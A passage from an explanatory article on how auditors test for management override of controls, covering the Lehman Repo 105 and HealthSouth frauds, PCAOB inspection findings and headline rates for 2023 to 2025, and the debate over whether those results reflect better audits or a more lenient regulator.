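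A shared economic shock can produce the same pattern within a single year. Suppose the auditor reviews eight different estimates, covering unpaid bills, unsold goods, property values and so on. An unexpected recession could make all eight too optimistic at once. If the chance of such a recession is 10%, and the errors are otherwise independent, the chance of all eight favouring profit is

0.1 + 0.9 × 1/256 ≈ 10%

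which is more than 25 times as high as before. The auditor has much less evidence than the number of estimates suggests, because one event could explain them all.

Counting how many errors fall in each direction would also fail to catch smoothing. If managers set aside too much in four good years and too little in four bad ones, the errors split evenly, as they might by chance. The auditor would have to compare each error with the gap between profit and its target that year. If all eight errors moved profit towards the target, the probability of that happening by chance would again be 1 in 256 on the same assumptions.

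### Asking what a deal was for

Paragraph .66 of the PCAOB's AS 2401 defines significant unusual transactions as large deals outside the company's normal course of business, or that appear unusual because of their timing, size or nature. Auditors find them by questioning management, reading board minutes and testing journal entries. They also watch for signs of undisclosed related parties, such as a supplier that an executive secretly owns.

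For each deal they identify, auditors follow the steps in paragraph .66A to find out its business purpose. They read the contracts and check whether the terms match the explanations they've been given. They check that the company authorised the deal under its own policies, and consider whether the other party can meet its financial obligations. For example, a software company might sell a $10 million licence on 30 December to a firm with $50,000 in the bank. Either the buyer won't pay or someone is giving it the money. If the money comes from the software company, the software company is funding its own sale. Auditors should also consider asking the buyer to confirm the terms, including whether there is a side agreement to take the licence back.

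As with journal entries, checking that a deal was authorised does little to rule out override, because the executive behind the deal can often approve it too. A valid signature therefore shows only that senior people wanted the deal, though a missing one is still a warning sign. Board approval is stronger evidence, provided the directors knew what the deal was for. That is probably why the PCAOB also has auditors consider whether management discussed the deal and its accounting with the board or one of its committees.

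Paragraph .67 lists further matters for the auditor to evaluate, including:

- whether the deal is overly complex, for example because it passes through several companies in the same group
- whether it involves related parties that the company had not disclosed to the auditor
- whether the other party could carry it out without the company's help
- whether it lacks economic substance, as when a company makes a deal shortly before the period ends and undoes it shortly afterwards
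- whether it lets the company reach a financial target
- whether management cares more about the accounting treatment than about what the deal achieves

A legitimate deal can have some of these features, since companies often have good reasons to finish a sale before year-end. Under paragraph .67A, the auditor must also evaluate whether the company has accounted for the deal properly and disclosed what readers need to know about it.

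Paragraph 52 of the IAASB's ISA 240 requires auditors to make the same judgement about a deal's business rationale, but doesn't set out how to reach it. The IAASB's guidance lists similar warning signs, plus inadequate documentation.

### Lehman Brothers and Repo 105

The American investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy in September 2008, and the lawyer Anton Valukas investigated its collapse as the court's examiner. His *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010) devotes a volume to transactions that Lehman called Repo 105.

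In an ordinary repurchase agreement, or repo, a bank exchanges securities such as bonds for cash and agrees to take them back on a set date, repaying the cash with interest. This is effectively a short loan, so the bank keeps the bonds on its balance sheet and records a debt. In a Repo 105, Lehman handed over at least $105 of bonds for every $100 of cash, more than lenders normally required, and recorded the transaction as a sale because of this larger margin. The bonds came off its balance sheet and it recorded no debt, although it had agreed to take them back, usually after seven to ten days. It did the same with shares, at $108 for every $100.

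Lehman used the cash to pay off other debts, which reduced both its assets and its liabilities. A few days into the new quarter it borrowed money, bought the securities back and returned them to the balance sheet.

Valukas concluded that the purpose was to lower Lehman's reported net leverage, which is net assets divided by tangible equity (roughly the shareholders' stake in the bank). The higher the ratio, the smaller the loss that could wipe out that stake. A bank with $400 billion of net assets and $25 billion of tangible equity has net leverage of 16. Removing $50 billion of assets in this way lowers the ratio to 14, even though the assets return the following week.

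From mid-2007, investors were pressing investment banks to reduce their leverage. Lehman could have sold some of its property loans, but only at a heavy loss. It expanded its use of Repo 105 instead:

| End of quarter | Assets removed through Repo 105 | Reported net leverage | Net leverage without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| 29 February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
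| 31 May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

These differences are large by Lehman's own standard. According to the auditor's working papers, Lehman usually considered a change of 0.1 in net leverage big enough to justify reopening a closed balance sheet.

Several of the PCAOB's current warning signs fit these transactions. Lehman's use of them rose just before each quarter ended, and managers relied on them to meet balance-sheet targets. On 28 February 2008, one manager asked a colleague for another $2 billion through Repo 105 or outright sales, and wrote, "Cost is irrelevant, we need to do it." Lehman could have borrowed more cheaply through ordinary repos, using the same securities and mostly the same lenders. Martin Kelly, its global financial controller, told Valukas that the transactions' only purpose was to shrink the balance sheet.

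The arrangements were also complicated. Lehman could not find an American law firm willing to give an opinion that the transactions were sales under US law. It relied instead on an English-law opinion from the London firm Linklaters, and its American units transferred their securities to its London company to carry out the deals. In its published accounts, Lehman said that it treated repos as financing, and it did not mention Repo 105.

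Reading the contracts or checking the lenders' finances might have revealed little, since these were real transactions with much the same parties as Lehman's ordinary repos. An auditor who checked whether the transactions were authorised would have found nothing wrong if they looked only at Lehman's written accounting policy, which allowed Repo 105. But senior managers had also set a limit on the transactions, which was $25 billion at quarter-end as of January 2008. Lehman used about twice that in each of the next two quarters, so comparing the totals with the limit would have revealed the breach. The former directors told Valukas that they had not known about the transactions, and The Economist (2010) reported that the chief executive, Richard Fuld, said the same.

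An auditor might not have considered Repo 105 unusual, because investment banks do repos every day and Lehman had used this version since about 2001. Lehman also had internal rules telling staff to keep the amount during the month at about 80% of the month-end figure, and not to let month-end use exceed 120% of the daily average. A former financial controller said the rules were meant to ensure that the transactions had a legitimate business purpose. Valukas could see no reason for them except to avoid attracting attention, and he found that Lehman did not follow them. The timing and size of the transactions were unusual, but an auditor would have had to compare the amounts at quarter-end with those in between to notice.

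### The auditor's position

Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, had known about the Repo 105 policy for years. Its lead audit partner, William Schlich, told Valukas that the firm had considered how Lehman interpreted the accounting rule on sales of financial assets and was comfortable with the policy. He said the audit did not require the firm to consider the volume or timing of the transactions. In his view, the assets came off the balance sheet as a consequence of the accounting rules, and this was not the motive for the deals. Ernst & Young did not evaluate whether the deals lacked a business purpose.

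In August and November 2007, Lehman gave the auditors a document showing $24.5 billion of Repo 105 transactions at the end of November 2006 and $29.3 billion at the end of February 2007. Schlich did not know whether anyone at his firm had asked for more recent numbers.

A more direct warning came from Matthew Lee, a senior vice president in Lehman's finance division, who had written to senior managers in May 2008 about possible accounting problems. On 12 June he told Schlich and another Ernst & Young partner, Hillary Hansen, that Lehman had used Repo 105 to move $50 billion off its balance sheet at the end of the quarter. Hansen recorded this in her notes. Schlich later said he did not remember Lee saying this, but he did not dispute the notes. The two partners asked a Lehman executive about the figure. According to Schlich, the executive said he knew nothing about it, and the partners did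 not follow it up.

Ernst & Young met the board's audit committee the next day and did not mention the allegation, although the directors had asked to hear about every claim Lee made. The firm did not mention it at two further meetings in July either, and it signed its report on Lehman's second-quarter accounts between those two meetings.

Valukas concluded that there was enough evidence to bring claims of professional negligence against Ernst & Young before a court, but he did not conclude that the firm was liable. He did not decide whether Lehman had complied with the accounting rule on sales, because he thought its accounts could be misleading even if it had.

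Ernst & Young defended its work in a statement quoted in Accountancy Age's *E&Y “negligent” in Lehman audits, report claims*. It said that its last audit was for the year ending 30 November 2007, and that in its opinion Lehman had presented those accounts fairly under US accounting principles. It had only reviewed the 2008 quarters, and a review involves less testing than an audit. Valukas acknowledged that the firm might have valid defences, since many auditing standards offer general guidance instead of fixed rules, and management is responsible for preparing the accounts. Lehman's former directors disagreed about whether the transactions were important. Henry Kaufman said that $50 billion was not significant even if it changed net leverage by about two points, whereas Christopher Gent said that such a volume should have gone to the audit committee for investigation.

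The claim that volume did not matter is the weakest part of the auditor's case. An auditor can check whether a single repo qualifies as a sale without knowing how many others there are, but needs the total to judge whether the balance sheet misleads its readers. Schlich first told Valukas that volume had no bearing on whether a financial statement was materially misleading. When pressed, he accepted that it was a factor in balance-sheet issues.

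## How well do auditors carry out these tests?

Ernst & Young's work for Lehman became public because the bank collapsed and a court appointed an examiner. Most of the public evidence on ordinary American audits comes from PCAOB inspections. Inspectors keep finding auditors who skip parts of the journal-entry test, and some who skip all of it. The headline inspection results have improved greatly since 2023, but they leave out many of the failures that matter for management override.

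### How an inspection works

Each year the PCAOB inspects every firm that audits more than 100 listed companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. In 2024 it inspected 171 firms and reviewed parts of more than 800 audits, according to its *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025).

At the firms it inspects annually, the PCAOB chooses about three-quarters of the audits it reviews because they look risky, such as audits of regional banks or of companies that have just bought a competitor. It chooses others at random, and a small team picks a few more to study a new issue, such as how auditors deal with a company's use of AI.

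Inspectors review selected parts of an audit, called "focus areas", and do not redo the audit itself. They usually choose the complex or risky parts and those where auditors have often gone wrong. They also sample some areas they seldom look at, and in 2024 they found a deficiency in 10% of these, mostly in accounts such as expenses and debt. The audit firm has no say in which audits or areas the inspectors choose.

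The inspectors then read the workpapers, which are the auditor's record of the tests, and interview the people who did the tests. Most inspections take place within seven months of the audit report. The PCAOB has shortened the time firms have to put the final file together after releasing a report from 45 days to 14, partly to leave less time for anyone to alter the file improperly.

If the inspectors still see a problem after discussing it with the audit team, they set it out in a document called a comment form, and the firm can reply in writing. The PCAOB then decides whether the problem belongs in its inspection report, and in which part:

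- Part I.A covers audits in which the firm gave an opinion without enough evidence to support it. This can be the opinion on the accounts or the separate opinion on internal controls that auditors of larger listed companies must also give.
- Part I.B covers other breaches of the PCAOB's standards and rules.
- Part I.C covers possible breaches of the rules on the auditor's independence.
- Part II covers weaknesses in how the firm manages the quality of its audits. The PCAOB keeps this part secret unless the firm fails to fix the weaknesses within 12 months.

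Inspectors can report a failure in testing journal entries in either Part I.A or Part I.B. Suppose an auditor tested a company's sales and costs thoroughly but never checked that the list of journal entries was complete. The inspectors might decide that the auditor still had enough evidence for the opinion and report the failure in Part I.B. If the rest of the work was weak, the same failure might contribute to a Part I.A finding.

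### What auditors get wrong

In January 2025 PCAOB staff wrote that they were still finding a large number of deficiencies in the testing of journal entries, and listed common ones at firms that audit smaller listed companies. Their March 2025 report on the 2024 inspections covers firms of every size and has much the same list. Each failure leaves a different opening for an executive who wants to hide a false entry:

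| What the auditor did not do | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|
| Select any entries for testing | Any false entry |
| Test whether the list of entries was complete | Entries that someone had removed from the list |
| Support the choice of selection criteria | False entries of a kind the criteria do not cover |
| Test the entries that met the criteria, or justify leaving some out | False entries among those left out |
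| Examine the documents behind selected entries | A false entry with a plausible explanation |

Some of these failures are more serious than others. An auditor who selected nothing has not done the test, and skipping the completeness test is also serious because no later step makes up for it. Failing to support the choice of criteria is less serious, since the auditor may have chosen sensible ones and neglected to write down why.

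Leaving flagged entries untested is harder to excuse as poor paperwork, because the auditor already knew they looked suspicious. Time pressure is one likely reason auditors don't test them.

Before testing entries, some audit teams did not hold the required discussion about how fraud might happen at the company, or did not ask managers and the audit committee about fraud risks. Especially at smaller companies, some auditors did not identify and test any control to prevent one person from both preparing and posting an entry without approval. If no such control exists, an executive can do both without having to override a control.

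Auditors also struggle with estimates. In some audits, the team evaluated the main assumptions behind an estimate only by reading the company's own memos about it. PCAOB staff warn that auditors may anchor on management's figure and give too much weight to evidence that supports it. These biases make it easier for an executive to slant an estimate.

None of the staff's examples of fraud-related deficiencies involve the retrospective review of estimates or the business purpose of unusual transactions. Auditors may perform these procedures better, inspectors may look at them less often, or failures may be harder to see in the workpapers. For example, an inspector can easily tell that nobody tested whether a list was complete, but may find it hard to show that an auditor accepted a weak explanation for a transaction.

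Neither staff document gives the share of audits with each failure. A chart in the March report divides fraud-related deficiencies by the rule the auditor broke, but doesn't give the totals. If half of one group's deficiencies concerned journal entries, that could mean two out of four or 50 out of 100. According to the report, the consideration of fraud and communication with audit committees were the two most common subjects of Part I.B findings in 2024.

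Most of the common deficiencies in the March 2025 report had also appeared in the report on the 2023 inspections. The problems continued in the 2025 inspections of auditors of broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. The PCAOB reviewed 103 of these audits at 61 audit firms and found the most deficiencies in journal entries, revenue and the evaluation of audit results, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that 66% of broker-dealer audits had faults, down from more than 75% a year earlier.

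Much of this looks preventable, because the tests that auditors skipped are not technically difficult. The January paper describes how some firms try to prevent it. Some use software to check that the list of entries is complete and to select suspicious ones. Their teams must consult colleagues if they don't use the software or don't test every entry it selects. Other firms bring in IT specialists, or have someone review the journal-entry work before the firm issues its opinion. Such a review can catch a skipped step before investors rely on the accounts, whereas an inspection months later comes too late for those who already have.

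### The headline rates

The PCAOB's best-known measure is the percentage of inspected audits with at least one Part I.A finding. Across all firms, this rate fell from 46% in 2023 to an estimated 39% in 2024. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026), citing the regulator's October 2026 staff report, gives a revised rate of 38% for 2024 and a rate of 23% for 2025. The 2025 figure covers parts of 780 audits at 143 firms.

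The Big Four (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC) audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the US stock market. The four firms' combined rate fell to 8%. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) gives the 2025 rates for each of the six largest firms.

| Audits with a Part I.A finding | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 46% | 38% | 23% |
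| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| Other US firms inspected every year | 53% | 52% | 18% |
| US firms inspected every three years | 65% | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US firms in global networks | 35% | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 81% | 76% | 58% |

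Small differences between firms could easily be due to chance. The PCAOB reviewed 64 audits at each of the Big Four in 2025, so Deloitte's 5% is three audits and KPMG's 13% is eight. The gap between the largest firms and the small non-US ones is far too big to be due to chance, although the PCAOB inspects different small firms each year.

### What the rates leave out

Inspectors choose most audits based on risk, so the rate does not estimate how many audits in general are defective. Randomly chosen audits give a better estimate. In 2024 the PCAOB expected about 19% of its randomly chosen audits to have a Part I.A finding, compared with 37% of those chosen for risk. The gap was much smaller in 2023, when the figures were 39% and 40%. Fewer audits are chosen randomly, so their percentages are less certain.

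The bigger problem for anyone interested in override is that the rate ignores Part I.B. These are the PCAOB's results for the random picks:

| Out of every 100 randomly chosen audits | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one Part I.A finding | 39 | 19 |
| Only Part I.B or Part I.C findings | 28 | 57 |
| No deficiency | 33 | 24 |

These audits improved greatly in 2024 by the headline measure, but the share with some kind of deficiency rose from 67% to 76%. Auditors may have made fewer serious mistakes but more minor ones, or inspectors may have become more willing to classify a problem as minor. In 2024 the PCAOB also began carrying out certain procedures on every audit it inspected, which may have uncovered minor breaches it would previously have missed.

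Fraud procedures are one of the most common subjects in Part I.B, so a firm could have a low headline rate and still test journal entries badly. The fall to 8% at the Big Four is therefore weak evidence that those firms have become better at looking for override.

A finding also doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit profession, makes this point in *PCAOB Inspection Reports*. It counts only one restatement, a company's correction of accounts it has already published, among 312 of the audits that the PCAOB reviewed in 2025. The center also cautions against comparing firms or years, because the PCAOB selects particular audits and risky areas. That caution applies to good results as well as bad ones.

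One restatement in 312 audits is reassuring about ordinary errors but is weak evidence about override. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that executives at one company in 100 have falsified the accounts, and that auditors skip an essential test in one audit in five. If the two are unrelated, both will be true in one audit in 500. In 312 audits, auditors would therefore miss fewer than one fraud on average by skipping the test, even if the test would have exposed every such fraud. A restatement also requires someone to discover the problem, so the count would leave out any fraud that stayed hidden.

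### Did audits improve, or did the regulator become more lenient?

The firms say that their work has improved. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28% to 5% in a year, the largest drop among the Big Four. The firm credits its "transformation" in a statement quoted in Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won’t Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms*, and has also pointed to its spending on technology and on training and keeping staff. PCAOB staff gave similar reasons for the smaller improvement in 2024. They had seen firms train junior staff more, supervise audits more closely, strengthen their central quality teams and have people work together in person.

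George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer in the PCAOB's Office of General Counsel, is sceptical of the Big Four's inspection results. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), a September post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, he asks whether the regulator has become lax. The US government has put the PCAOB under heavy pressure since early 2025. The House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, although the Senate removed that provision. The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, replaced all but one of its board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff.

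Kramer calculates that if the Big Four's true rate had not changed, the chance of a fall as large as the one in 2025 would be about 1 in 14,000. For Ernst & Young alone, he puts the chance at 1 in 6,000. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, but the fall could reflect better audits, softer inspections or an easier selection of audits. He also argues that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%, not 8%. This argument is weaker because he bases the trend on only two or three earlier years.

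Kramer's other main clue is the dates on the reports. In 2025, all four firms' reports had the same date. In 2026, the reports on Deloitte and KPMG were dated 21 May, PwC's 12 June and Ernst & Young's 22 July. An audit firm has 30 days to challenge a draft report before the PCAOB, and can then ask the SEC to review the final version. Kramer suggests that some firms may have persuaded the PCAOB to remove findings. He thinks a successful appeal to the SEC is less likely, because the PCAOB would normally have published a redacted report during the appeal, and none appeared. He quotes a law firm telling its readers in July that there had "never been a better time" to challenge findings.

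Kramer accepts that this is speculation about a confidential process. The dates would fit a successful challenge, but also an unsuccessful one or an ordinary delay.

However, the new board members cannot be responsible for the whole improvement. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025) reported that in September 2025, five months before the new members took office, the acting chair, George Botic, said he was certain that the largest firms' rates were coming down again. But he also said it was too early to know by how much, so the new members could still have affected the final figure.

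The October 2026 figures, published after Kramer's post, also count against his suspicion that the regulator was protecting the largest firms in particular. The rate for the other US firms it inspects every year fell by about two-thirds, a slightly larger proportional drop than the Big Four's. Leniency towards all firms would fit these drops better, but it wouldn't fit the slight rise in the rate for non-US firms in global networks.

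The PCAOB's disciplinary record does not settle how well auditors carry out these tests either. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reported that the PCAOB's actions against auditors fell from 51 to 37 in 2025, and that penalties halved to about $17.6 million. However, the PCAOB completed most of the 37 cases before its previous chair, Erica Williams, was forced out that July.

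Kramer had complained that the PCAOB published the August reports without any study of why the results were so good. Jha reported that its new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, said in October that it was working to identify the causes.

Some of the fall is probably real improvement, since the fall began before the change of leadership and reached many kinds of firm, but we can't tell how much from the published rates. The draft reports would be far better evidence, because they would show whether the inspectors' original findings had disappeared from the final versions. Kramer points out that audit firms are free to discuss the drafts with their clients' audit committees, and urges the committees to ask what changed. Congress could also ask about the changes.

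### Plans to inspect firms' quality controls

The PCAOB intends to change what it inspects. In April 2026 Logothetis called this the regulator's top priority and said inspectors should use firms' internal assessments to find risky clients and areas, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). In May the PCAOB set up a council of outsiders to advise on the changes, and in August it published some of the material the council had discussed (PCAOB, 2026).

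The plan depends partly on a new standard, QC 1000, which requires each audit firm to run a system for managing the quality of its audits and to evaluate it every year. The standard takes effect on 15 December 2026 (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB shares Q&A on QC 1000*). In June the PCAOB proposed removing several of its requirements, including one for the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their systems (Corso, 2026, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). It adopted amendments to the standard on 9 September (PCAOB, 2026, *All Auditor Updates*).

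Slides that PCAOB staff prepared for the council show how the new inspections might work. The board has not approved them. Inspectors would first judge how risky each firm is, using factors such as staff turnover, how it pays its partners and how often its clients restate their accounts. They would then test the firm's main quality controls, for example over training, workload and the use of AI. They would still review individual audits, with the number depending on the firm's risk. For a large firm, the slides suggest 10 to 25 ordinary reviews if the risk is low and 25 to 60 if it is high, plus some that target particular risks or test the quality controls. Each of the Big Four had 64 audits reviewed in 2025. Logothetis has said the new approach could mean inspecting more audits in total, so the effect will depend on the number and depth of these extra reviews.

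Inspectors have good reason to look at the whole firm, because if its standard checklist leaves out the completeness test, hundreds of audit teams may make the same mistake. Correcting the checklist would help all of them. Reviewing 64 audits might reveal the pattern, but only if the inspectors happened to look at journal entries in enough of them.

Inspectors who review a firm's systems face the same drawback as auditors who rely on a company's controls. They may confirm that the firm requires its teams to test every suspicious entry, and that a partner signed a form saying this was done, but only the audit file shows whether anyone examined the entries. If inspectors spend more time on firms' systems and less on files, they may miss the kinds of failure that the PCAOB listed in 2025.

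Under the proposal in the slides, a scale of severity would also replace Parts I.A, I.B and I.C of the reports, with "audit failure" as the worst grade. The reports would still publicly disclose significant breaches that fall short of audit failure, but not those that inspectors consider less than significant, which now appear in Part I.B. Weaknesses in the firm's quality controls would still be secret at first.

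For tests of management override, a lot would depend on what inspectors consider significant. If they put a missing completeness test in the lowest category because the company's accounts seem to be right, the public would stop hearing about it. Published results could then improve because of the new categories, and it would be even harder to tell whether auditors had started doing the tests.

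## Do the tests catch override when they are done properly?

Even an auditor who completes every test may miss false entries if executives know which entries the auditor examines and make the false ones look different. Staff at HealthSouth, an American chain of rehabilitation clinics and surgery centres, reportedly did this by keeping false entries below the size that its auditor, Ernst & Young, examined.

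### HealthSouth's small entries

The SEC sued HealthSouth and its founder, Richard Scrushy, in March 2003. According to the SEC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief*, Scrushy told managers to "fix it" whenever profits fell short of what stock analysts expected. Senior accounting staff then held what they called "family meetings" to decide which false entries to make. The SEC alleged that these entries inflated pre-tax profit by about $1.4 billion in three and a half years:

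| Period | Actual pre-tax profit | Reported pre-tax profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | −$191 million | $230 million |
| 2000 | $194 million | $559 million |
| 2001 | $9 million | $434 million |
| First half of 2002 | $157 million | $340 million |

Five defendants pleaded guilty and admitted conspiring with senior officers to fill the gap between the company's true earnings and Wall Street's expectations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Scrushy denied wrongdoing, and a jury acquitted him of the criminal charges in 2005.

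The accountants raised profit mostly by changing an estimate of the difference between what clinics billed and what insurers would pay. The SEC says they chose it partly because an estimate leaves few documents for an auditor to check. They had to add the same amount to another account, so they invented equipment and other assets at clinics around the country. They passed the amounts through several intermediate entries to make them harder to trace, and varied the amounts because identical additions at every clinic would have looked suspicious.

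The SEC says HealthSouth also knew that the auditors questioned additions to a clinic's assets only above a certain amount, and took care to stay below it. The SEC's complaint does not give the amount. Michael Vines, who worked in HealthSouth's fixed assets department until May 2002, agreed with a congressman at a hearing in October 2003 that Ernst & Young did not look at anything under $5,000 (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *The Financial Collapse of HealthSouth*, 2004). He said his supervisor had told him to move expenses of between $500 and just under $5,000 into asset accounts. WorldCom had also disguised expenses as assets, but in entries of hundreds of millions of dollars.

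It is less certain that the whole fraud fitted under the $5,000 limit. In 1999 the accountants had to hide an average of about $105 million a quarter. Splitting that into entries of less than $5,000 would take more than 21,000 entries a quarter, or about 12 for each of the company's roughly 1,800 sites. This is possible, but the limit for the invented assets may have been higher than the one Vines described.

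James Lamphron, the Ernst & Young partner in charge of the audit from 2000, told the U.S. House of Representatives in November 2003 that nobody had established whether the entries Vines described were part of the main fraud. He said Bill Owens, a former controller who had pleaded guilty, had indicated through a lawyer that they were not. Vines, however, agreed with a congressman that more than a billion dollars had been moved from expenses to assets.

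These audits came before SAS 99 made tests for override compulsory, although Lamphron said his firm had adopted many of the standard's provisions early, in 2002. HealthSouth shows how staff can get around a predictable audit, but it isn't a fair test of today's rules.

### Why a known test misses more

Checking only entries above a size limit makes sense when an auditor is looking for honest mistakes. A clerk who records a bill wrongly does not know or care whether the auditor will check it, so mistakes occur on both sides of the limit, and the large ones account for most of the total error. Someone committing fraud who knows the limit can keep each false entry below it, so the auditor learns very little about the smaller entries by checking the larger ones.

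Suppose an executive wants to add $1 million of nonexistent equipment to the accounts, and the auditor examines every addition of $5,000 or more. If the executive splits the amount into 250 entries of $4,000 each, the auditor would examine none of them, and examining the larger entries more carefully would not help.

Now suppose the auditor also examines 1% of the smaller entries, chosen at random. The chance of picking at least one of the 250 false entries is

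1 − 0.99^250 ≈ 92%

The size limit and the random sample work much better together than either does alone. Splitting the money into small entries gets it past the size limit but gives the random sample many more chances to pick one. If the executive had used a single $1 million entry, a 1% random sample would probably have missed it, but the size limit would have caught it.

But if the company can produce a convincing invoice nine times out of ten, each false entry has only a 0.1% chance of exposure, and the chance of catching any of them falls to

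1 − 0.999^250 ≈ 22%

This also assumes that the company cannot predict which small entries the auditor will choose, and that each forgery succeeds or fails independently of the others.

At HealthSouth, extra scrutiny may have moved the fraud without stopping it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* of Scrushy alleges that the conspirators made few if any false entries for sites in certain states, because regulators there required separate audits of some facilities. It says they also avoided certain accounts of facilities run in partnership with doctors, perhaps because the doctors had a reason to check the figures. If this is right, the extra audits protected the accounts they covered. Yet the indictment puts the fictitious income at about $2.7 billion between 1996 and 2003, so the conspirators evidently found enough other accounts to falsify.

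The auditor's check on cash had a similar gap. Ernst & Young asked banks to confirm the balances of about 50 of HealthSouth's more than 2,600 cash accounts, choosing the largest and most active. Lamphron said this was well within industry standards. Prosecutors later alleged that the company had invented $370 million of cash. Choosing the largest accounts covers the most money for the least work, but anyone who knows the method can record invented cash in the smaller ones.

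### Making the tests harder to predict

Paragraph 43 of the IAASB's ISA 240 requires auditors to build "an element of unpredictability" into the nature, timing and extent of their procedures. At a company like HealthSouth, an auditor could change the nature of a test by going to see a piece of equipment instead of asking for its invoice. They could change the timing by testing additions from February as well as December, and the extent by examining some additions of a few hundred dollars.

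This need not be expensive. If half of a company's clinics have false additions in their books, an auditor who picks five clinics at random and examines every addition at each one has a 97% chance (1 − 0.5^5) of including at least one affected clinic. HealthSouth's accountants spread the false assets across many sites to keep each amount small, which would have made this kind of test more likely to find some of them.

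An auditor who chooses an entry at random may lose the element of surprise before seeing the evidence. The auditor still has to ask the company for the invoice, and staff then know which document to forge. Vines described such a forgery at HealthSouth. After the auditors asked about an addition to one site's assets, his supervisor found a real purchase of about the same amount, scanned the invoice and altered it on a computer before giving it to them. Vines agreed that the company had used paperwork for an asset in Massachusetts to support one in Kansas that did not exist.

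Forging the invoice would not have helped if the auditor had gone to Kansas to look for the asset or asked the supplier where it was delivered. Surprise is therefore most useful when the auditor can get the evidence without relying on the people under suspicion.

The standard does not set a minimum amount of unpredictability, so an auditor could change one minor test and repeat the rest from last year. Unpredictable tests also take time, and companies press auditors on deadlines and fees. The SEC's *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, an October 2022 statement by its accounting staff, lists these pressures among the things that can distract auditors from fraud. It adds that audit firms may unintentionally discourage scepticism in how they evaluate junior staff.

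SEC staff also advise auditors not to respond to a higher risk of fraud just by taking bigger samples. At HealthSouth, for example, an auditor who doubled the number of additions examined above $5,000 would still have seen none of the entries below that amount.

Auditors' mindsets also affect their ability to detect fraud risks and respond to them, according to research by Bauer and colleagues (2020) cited by the SEC's staff. The staff are wary even of "trust but verify", because an auditor who starts by trusting management may not challenge its evidence hard enough. Paragraph 42 of ISA 240 addresses the same problem by requiring auditors to design tests that do not favour evidence supporting management's claims.

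### Could a better search have found the entries?

HealthSouth's false entries left visible signs. Diana Henze, a vice president of finance, ran the process that combined the company's figures each quarter. She told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that after the accounts seemed finished, managers would ask her to reopen them for more entries, sometimes for the third or fourth time, and profits would then jump. As far as she could remember, the changes never reduced profit, and they always brought earnings per share up to what analysts expected.

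In late 1999 Henze complained to Kelly Cullison, who ran the compliance department day to day, and told her how to search the accounting system for the suspicious entries. Cullison ran the searches and found large amounts. She could not see the supporting documents, so she took the complaint to her superior, who later told her the case was closed. The SEC sued more than three years after Henze's complaint.

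This is encouraging evidence for journal-entry testing, because a simple search found suspicious entries during a real fraud. The people hiding the fraud had apparently disguised its effect on the asset accounts better than its effect on profit. An auditor following today's standards would look for entries made after the accounts seemed finished, and might well have selected these. But Cullison had help from a colleague who had watched the numbers change for several quarters, and an outside auditor would have had to work out what to search for.

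Software can search for unusual entries without such a tip. It learns which combinations of accounts, amounts, times and users are normal at a company and flags entries that do not fit. SEC staff say that technology can help auditors notice unexpected relationships, but that it works best alongside professional judgement and other tests.

The main difficulty is false alarms. Take again a company with 50 false entries in a million, and suppose that the software flags 90% of the false entries and only 1% of the honest ones. These error rates sound good, but they produce a long list:

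| | Entries in the ledger | Entries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| False | 50 | 45 |
| Honest | 999,950 | about 10,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | about 10,045 |

Only about one flagged entry in 223 is false. To give the auditor a list of 100 entries that includes all 45 of these false entries, the software could flag at most 55 of the 999,950 honest ones, or about one in 18,000. Many honest entries look odd because companies buy competitors, correct mistakes and change their accounting systems.

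A high detection rate can also mislead if researchers measured it on false entries they planted. Researchers who plant entries know exactly which ones the software should find, whereas nobody can be sure of having found every false entry in a real ledger. But the resulting rate only measures how well the software finds the kinds of entry the researchers thought of. A person committing fraud can make an entry look ordinary, so the rate in a real case could be much lower. Testing the software on ledgers from proven frauds would avoid this problem, but those are mostly frauds that somebody managed to discover.

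The software also needs the right data. Representative Diana DeGette showed Lamphron records that the committee had obtained from Vines. In them, HealthSouth had reclassified ordinary bills as "software capital internet costs", including a $541.73 bill from a carpet and tile company. A person or a program with both the supplier's name and the new label could spot the mismatch immediately, but Lamphron agreed that the lists HealthSouth gave Ernst & Young showed only the label.

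### A tip that led nowhere

After leaving HealthSouth, Vines emailed Ernst & Young in mid-2002 to say that the company had moved expenses into asset accounts, and he named three expense accounts. Lamphron received the email on 1 July and called HealthSouth's controller the next day. He let the company investigate first, and its managers reported their findings on 8 July. Owens was among those Lamphron had contacted.

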